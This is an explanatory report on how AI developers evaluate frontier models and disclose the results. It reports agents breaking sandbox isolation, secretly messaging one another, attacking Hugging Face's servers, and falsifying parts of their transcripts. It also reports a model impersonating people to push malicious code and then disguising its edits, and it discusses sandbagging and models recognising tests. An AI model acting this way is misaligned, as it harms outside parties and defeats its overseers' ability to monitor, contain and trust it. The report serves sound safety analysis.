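Developers also adapt by patching the weaknesses testers find, so the released system may be harder to attack than the one tested, and the attack success rate measured before the patches no longer applies to it.

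### A bypass three days after release

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In June, the US government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from this finding.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

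Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a narrow jailbreak. When the company launched the model, it said that such jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make serious jailbreaks hard to develop and to catch them through monitoring. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for investigations.

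Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new.

Others partly supported Anthropic's account of the finding, which the company had an obvious interest in playing down. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saying the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

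Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it stopped harmless coding and debugging more often. A developer that responds to every minor bypass this way will gradually make its model less useful to the people who defend software.

The pre-release tests had found several narrow breaks and no universal one. The Amazon finding was another narrow break, the kind of failure the tests had predicted, but they had not shown how much a narrow break should matter.

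Anthropic therefore proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft from Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could discover it

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives no advantage over existing tools gets a 0, regardless of its other scores. The Amazon finding would probably get a 0, based on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

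This is better than treating every bypass alike, but the scale has two weaknesses. One is that its comparison with existing tools changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but the same output would score 0 today. That is reasonable when scoring one jailbreak, but over several years the standard would loosen as attackers' other tools improved, much as later baselines make each new model's uplift look smaller.

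The other weakness is that the rating can understate the danger of methods kept secret. A method that takes months of specialist work to find gets the lowest score for discoverability, but the people most able to find one include state hackers, who would also not disclose it. Reviewers could raise the rating, but only for a method they knew about.

The scale has already changed what Anthropic reports. In June, Anthropic said that no one had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, it summarized the evidence on Fable 5.1 by saying that it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak. Trajectory Labs had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's September claim is still weaker than its June one, because a jailbreak can be universal without being easy to discover or use.

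### Misuse that developers have caught

After release, developers look for misuse by scanning conversations, tracing linked accounts and following tips from other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on some of the cases they find, partly to help other defenders. The reports usually describe who was behind an operation, how they used the model and how the company responded.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped find weak points, break into networks, choose which files to take and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The case fits a threat that developers had already anticipated, in which one person does work that used to require a team.

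Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a larger operation. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims.

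Pre-release tests had given only a general indication of this. Anthropic said its evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling in six months. It said it had expected the trend to continue, but that the speed with which attackers used this ability at scale stood out. The company's policy at the time set no formal threshold for hacking, so no score would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. The attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools. A test of whether a model can invent a new attack would have missed much of the danger, which came from running familiar attacks quickly against many targets.

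Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic's report lacked the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that security companies normally share so that others can look for the same intruder. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on logs that only it has.

Google's threat intelligence group reported a different kind of misuse in November 2025. It had found experimental malware, which it called PROMPTFLUX, designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. Google judged that the malware was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer, and disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it. The finding is a useful early warning, but it provides little information about actual harm.

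OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) is more reassuring. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in February 2024, including scams, covert influence operations and hacking groups. It found that people were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and it saw no sign that its models had given them new offensive abilities. This offers limited comfort, because the espionage campaign shows that enough speed can turn an old method into a larger threat.

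### The misuse that nobody counts

A developer can report only the misuse it detects. Even if it reports every case it catches, 40 cases could mean that 50 operations took place and it caught 80% of them, or that 4,000 took place and it caught 1%. The published reports don't give the detection rate, so nobody can calculate the total from them. An increase in reported cases from one year to the next could come from more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

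The missed cases probably also differ from the detected ones. Careless attackers who send obviously harmful requests from one account are easier to find than skilled ones, so the reports may make attackers as a group look less competent than they are. Detection can fail even when the company has every record it needs. Anthropic took months to notice that its own models had broken into three companies during tests.

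The same limit applies when a company looks for something specific. In 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. The finding about the examples is fairly strong, because Anthropic could compare them with its records. How much the review of recent use shows depends on how many successful attacks it would have recognised.

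Developers could measure that by having red-teamers run mock attacks through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and counting how many the staff catch. They could also compare the accounts flagged by two detection systems, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one system finds 40 malicious accounts, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The two systems together have found 58, so about 42 remain undetected. Like the 3/*n* bound, this estimate assumes independence. If the same disguise works against both systems, the real total will be higher.

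No such method would cover misuse on computers the developer doesn't control. In 2025, Ukrainian authorities and Google both described malware, linked to Russian military intelligence, that used an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba to generate its commands. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers. If the attackers had run the model on their own machines, no AI company would have had a record of the requests.

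## How realistic tests can be, and what has gone wrong inside them

A test predicts a model's real behavior better when its conditions are closer to real use. A hacker has an internet connection, ordinary software tools and plenty of time, so a model that lacks these in a test may fail at something it could do for a hacker. Testers also switch off the safeguards to measure the model's full ability. But a model with live tools and no safeguards can harm people outside the test.

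Testers usually compromise by using a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. Isolation makes the test less realistic, so testers often relax it. Two such arrangements went wrong in July 2026. In one, OpenAI gave models no direct internet access in its hacking tests but let them install software through an internal service. In the other, AISI gave models access to the open internet.

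Realism can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheap and very realistic, but it would involve testing on the systems of people who have no part in the test.

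### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks, to measure its models' hacking ability and decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the trouble came from a research model of similar size that the company did not intend to release. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others.

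OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these turned out to be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, established that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages in the software-installation service. Agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

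Some agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to join. Others had doubts but continued. One paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The first public accounts differed slightly, saying that the agents were after the answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags, but they wrongly inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

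Isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the installation service. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company missed several warnings. OpenAI reports that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the installation service. The security team closed the routes it had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

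Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert showed OpenAI that agents were interfering with its internal systems, and on 20 July its investigators linked this to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI then shut ExploitGym down, locked away the research model's weights and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

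The last change may matter most. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the comparison is biased in its favor. The right people had also received the alert on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

### Malicious code in a real software project

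A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

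In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

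AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time, and doing so might have allowed it to stop them sooner.

No model had to break out of anything in this case. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. The set-up does help explain the attacks. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. But Mythos 5 acted this way even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had asked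 it to impersonate anyone, so the deception is still informative about the model.

AISI has since started requiring a specific reason for internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI is also adding live monitoring and checking that each task can be solved as intended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

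Such searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of records the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

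### When a model recognises a test

Claude wrongly thought those targets were simulated, but models are often right when they suspect a test. This evaluation awareness may appear in a model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. It weakens a clean result, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and other models would sabotage safety research. It found no spontaneous sabotage, but cautioned that evaluation awareness might explain the result.

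The problem has grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.)

As a rough illustration, suppose a model behaves well in all 300 test scenarios. By the same method as for jailbreak attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 1%. But if it recognised the test in 96% of the scenarios and would have behaved well in those whatever its real tendencies, only 12 scenarios are informative. The upper bound for situations that the model takes to be real then rises to about 22%. This is a pessimistic case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not be convinced of it, and may behave the same either way.

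In Anthropic's own published measurements for Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was linked to the model's choices. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, because AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility of a test, whereas a high score from Anthropic requires a link to something the model then did.

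An average rate of test awareness can also hide differences between scenarios. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the share was much higher in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

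The main gap in Anthropic's disclosure, as cheema argues, is that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Readers need that estimate more than they need to know how often the model recognises a test. Recognising every test would pose no problem if the model acted the same in all of them, but a model that recognised only a tenth would be dangerous if it misbehaved in the rest.

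Bad test results are more robust than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI replayed its July test in a simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. Its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

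Newer Claude models behaved better in replays of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

### Conduct and ability

All of this concerns tests of conduct, which measure how a model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. If a model refuses such requests more readily when they appear to come from red-teamers, developers will overestimate how well its refusal training protects against real misuse. Classifiers should be less vulnerable to this problem, since they only score the text they are given.

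Tests of ability measure what a model can do when it tries. Knowing that it is being tested does little damage to the results by itself, because a model can recognise a hacking exercise and still do its best. The worry is that a model will fail on purpose, which is often called sandbagging. It might do so if it expected a high score to lead to retraining or tighter restrictions. The developer could then release the model with weak safeguards, and an attacker might later draw out the ability that the test missed.

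Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that evaluation awareness undermines evidence about models' dangerous abilities as well as their conduct, and that more capable models will probably hide this awareness better. The summer's incidents suggest otherwise about abilities, at least for hacking. The ExploitGym agents went to extraordinary lengths to raise their scores, so there is little reason to worry that they weren't trying.

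The agents did show some of the skills they would need to underperform deliberately, though. They studied how the test was scored, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so that the record showed different commands from the ones they had run. A model with a motive to score badly might be able to hide its ability with similar methods.

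Developers have some ways to check whether a model is withholding an ability. Further training on correct answers, one form of elicitation, may bring the ability out, and a score well below that of a weaker predecessor is a reason to investigate. The hardest case to detect would be a model that deliberately does slightly worse than it could and ends up just under a threshold, because such a small shortfall looks like ordinary error.

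### Three ways to make a clean result more convincing

One remedy is to make the scenarios harder to distinguish from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI company as research assistants. The models could barely tell these scenarios from real use. This kind of realism is much safer than a live internet connection, because the scenario only has to look real. But the 96% figure, which comes from a much newer model, suggests that scenarios realistic enough for one generation can fail with the next, although the tests may differ.

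Models that often meet convincing simulated people may also become more likely to assume that real people are fake, which is the mistake Mythos 5 kept making. In Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. That is the right goal, and evaluation awareness would matter much less if the model met it, but testers would still have to find out whether it does.

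Developers could instead replay real traffic by taking past conversations, removing the old model's replies and seeing how the new model responds. The requests are real, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. This should work well for common misuse, such as requests for help with fraud, but less well for rare misuse, since even millions of conversations may contain few serious attempts to make a weapon. Replaying is also difficult with agents, because once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the recorded responses from websites and programs no longer fit and the tester has to simulate the rest. Users may also object to the company reusing their conversations.

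Reading a model's internal activity, as Anthropic does, can reveal an awareness of being tested that the model never puts into words. This alone can't show how the model would have behaved without that awareness. To find out, researchers could try to suppress the internal signal and run the test again. A change in behaviour would be a serious warning, but the same behaviour would be reassuring only if they had suppressed the right signal and left the rest of the model intact.

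Of the three, realistic scenarios and readings of the model's internals seem most useful together, because the readings can show whether the model took the scenario as real. Outsiders usually can't take these readings, so developers would have to publish them or give testers more access.

### Did the tests work?

UK AISI describes the behaviour it found as exactly what it exists to uncover. Similarly, Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes the security company Irregular as saying that such findings demonstrate "the need for rigorous testing". This view has considerable merit, because before any comparable disaster occurred in ordinary use, the public learned that capable agents may deceive strangers or coordinate an attack to finish a task. Both organisations also published detailed reports and changed their practices.

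The other reading is that the developers could not contain what they were testing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that no outsider had meaningfully examined the internal monitoring and containment that failed.

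The favourable reading fits AISI better than OpenAI. AISI's own staff caught the problem within days and stopped it within the hour, although a stranger's caution had already prevented the worst outcome. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, and OpenAI realised a week later, after Hugging Face had gone public. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill, and it only accidentally revealed how the agents would behave, through an attack that harmed Hugging Face.

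Tighter sandboxes will help with the next test, but they may not be enough. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concludes that testing should begin during training, because a badly behaved model can do harm long before its release. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

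## What developers publish about their tests

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face would not ordinarily have had one. Readers need both the system card and the company's safety framework to understand how the company handles a danger. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together and describe its safeguards in depth.

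Anthropic's latest risk report describes the situation as of 15 July 2026. It includes notes on unreleased models and on what Anthropic redacted. The public version leaves out many of Anthropic's internal measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. For example, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Such comparisons avoid repeating expensive trials on models that are no more capable. But Anthropic had called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than its earlier verdicts. If that verdict was wrong, the mistake carries over to every model Anthropic compares with Mythos 5.

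### A checklist for test reports

Medical researchers follow reporting checklists when they publish clinical trials. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a similar checklist for chemical and biological tests of AI models, drawn up with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. For someone trying to judge a company's claim, the most useful ones amount to these questions:

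- Which version of the model did the company test, and with which safeguards on?
- What instructions, tools and computing budget did the model get?
- How many questions and runs were there, and how uncertain is the score?
- Who took the same test for comparison, and how well did they do?
- What score would have raised or removed concern, and did the company choose it beforehand?
- How did the company get from the scores to its conclusion, and what would have changed its mind?

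STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as it published enough detail for readers to see the flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write STREAM, then applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that at least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or said what result would have overturned its conclusion.

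Developers covered fewer of the criteria for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Missing details can change what a score appears to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have used it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement.

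Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, readers would get a very different impression of the risk from learning that the model performs about as well as experts than from learning that it outperforms its predecessor.

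Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed, and the expert-based thresholds in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra support that.

### Checking one biological claim

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic stated in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, meaning that a well-resourced team could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with the model. The table compares the evidence with the checklist.

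| Question | What Anthropic reports | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The final model for the automated CB-2 tests, and generally an earlier helpful-only version for tests with people | The card's summary states that all the tests used the final model |
| Elicitation | On an RNA design task, two hours of tool use, a million tokens and eight attempts | The prompts, and the effect of a larger budget by itself |
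| Sample size | Ratings from three chemistry experts, and five teams in a planning exercise | How Anthropic chose the experts |
| Human comparison | 57 skilled people on the RNA task | Human scores on the other automated CB-2 test |
| Threshold set in advance | Beating three-quarters of those people, or the best of them, counts as "notable" | Any result that would mean CB-2 |
| Conclusion | Four weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying | How often each weakness appeared |

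The contradiction about versions matters because the verdict rests mainly on the work with people. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were worse in the helpful-only version than in the released model. It says it saw them in the released model too, but admits that the difference slightly lowers its confidence. The caveat is candid, but a reader of the summary alone would not know it was needed.

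In the automatically scored RNA task, the model receives sequences with numerical scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It must then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of human participants on both parts, and one of its eight runs beat the best person at prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task. In a separate condition, the model had two million tokens, the graded reports of eight earlier attempts by an older model, and 24 hours rather than two hours. It improved on every measure, so the two-hour score understates what a patient team could get from the model.

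Anthropic calls these tests "necessary but insufficient", which is fair because designing a sequence is a small part of making a weapon. A high score alone therefore can't establish that a model has crossed CB-2, and the card gives no combination of results that would.

The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the strongest generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

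CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this result is weak evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Only five teams took part, they produced plans on paper, and every team had the model. The card also doesn't describe the plant experts as world-leading, so the exercise could not show whether the model replaces a world-leading expert.

The verdict therefore rests on the red-teamers' opinions of the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, accepted users' weak framing of a problem, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and presented guesses as firm figures. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion can noticeably change the overall result. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but the results include no comparison with people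 working without the model.

The weaknesses also differ in how much they protect against the attackers in question. Mistakes that take expertise to catch would stop a novice, but a well-resourced team could hire experts to catch them. The lack of new ideas is the better argument, because such a team would turn to a world-leading specialist for ideas.

Anthropic is probably right that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the same verdict on its more capable successor. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility in a planning exercise with that model. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

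Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an example of the evidence that would signal a substantially higher risk. A company could still revise its view as it learned more, but readers would see that the view had changed.

Scoring the Mythos 5.1 card with STREAM would miss much of this, because the first version of the checklist covers automated benchmarks but not red-teaming or trials with people. As models saturate the benchmarks, companies base more of their decisions on evidence that the checklist does not yet cover.

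### How much each company discloses

In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported their dangerous capability tests at length. xAI reported its tests briefly, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported none. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI gave no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It also found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the Chinese company Z.ai, but credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

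A company that publishes nothing about its tests may still have run some, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. This is most worrying when the company releases a model's weights, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral often do, because it can't withdraw the model if someone later shows it is dangerous.

A fair comparison of companies' published reports has to count missing information as a fault, because otherwise it will reward the companies that publish least. Anthropic's contradictory statements about versions are visible only because Anthropic described its testing in detail, and critics would find less to fault in a two-page report.

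Companies also differ in how openly they explain decisions made under uncertainty. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser, it said it was treating the system as High in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice. Readers can see how OpenAI made that decision, even if they disagree with it. Outsiders would find it harder to apply OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, because the company doesn't say how many "hardened real-world critical systems" a model must be able to attack, or how hardened they must be.

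### Reports that come late or go out of date

A report is most useful on the day a model is released, when customers and outside researchers first have to decide how far to trust it. Google let the public use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card in April. Reed and colleagues scored a version of the card dated 27 June. Calling a release experimental does little to reduce the risk of misuse if anyone can sign up.

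Even a report published on time can soon be out of date, because the company may change the system it describes. In August 2026, two months after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The change was meant to reduce false alarms, and Anthropic still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Since most flags are false alarms when attackers are rare, the change may not have made the model much easier to misuse, but it did make the original description of the safeguards out of date.

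In September, Anthropic wrote that it was releasing Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. By then, Fable 5 had operated under both stricter and looser settings, and it is unclear from the wording which ones Anthropic meant.

Dated revisions help with this problem. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. New products need such updates because an agent that works unattended can create risks that the original model's tests did not cover.

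Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lower standard.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with some of these gaps. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, if they make a material change to it, publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card.

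The law doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs. A developer could probably comply without giving its sample sizes, its elicitation methods or the scores of human experts, so the law requires much less than STREAM recommends. The fines for breaching a framework may even encourage vagueness, since a company is less likely to breach a framework that contains few precise commitments.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including models the public never sees. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to frameworks and disclosure and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

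The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Its AI Act has placed duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each model, including their reasons for releasing it. They have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than its users do, and the public has to trust them to notice weak reasoning in a developer's report.

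Anthropic has a voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California and European rules. The Mythos 5.1 card reports against both.

### Details that would help an attacker

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some of what they know: an attacker could learn from a report how to carry out a difficult step, or just that a particular method works. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of information that would be dangerous to publish: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. The same reasoning applies to working jailbreaks and transcripts of successful red-teaming sessions.

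Much of what is usually missing from the reports would be of no use to an attacker. This includes how many experts rated a model, how those experts scored on the same test, which version the company tested, how many runs it did, the margin of error and when the company chose its threshold. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic could have reported how often each of the four weaknesses appeared without describing any pathogen.

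It is harder to decide how much to publish about example questions and elicitation methods. A company can print one question with the pathogen and the technique blacked out, which still shows readers whether the test asks for a fact or a plan. Publishing a single question also does little to help future models memorise the test. Elicitation methods, the prompts and software that bring out a model's full ability, could help an attacker get the same results and may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing what is safe and showing the rest to an independent party, who can then publicly confirm that the company followed good practice. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason than public safety for keeping details from everyone, and a company that relies on it should say so.

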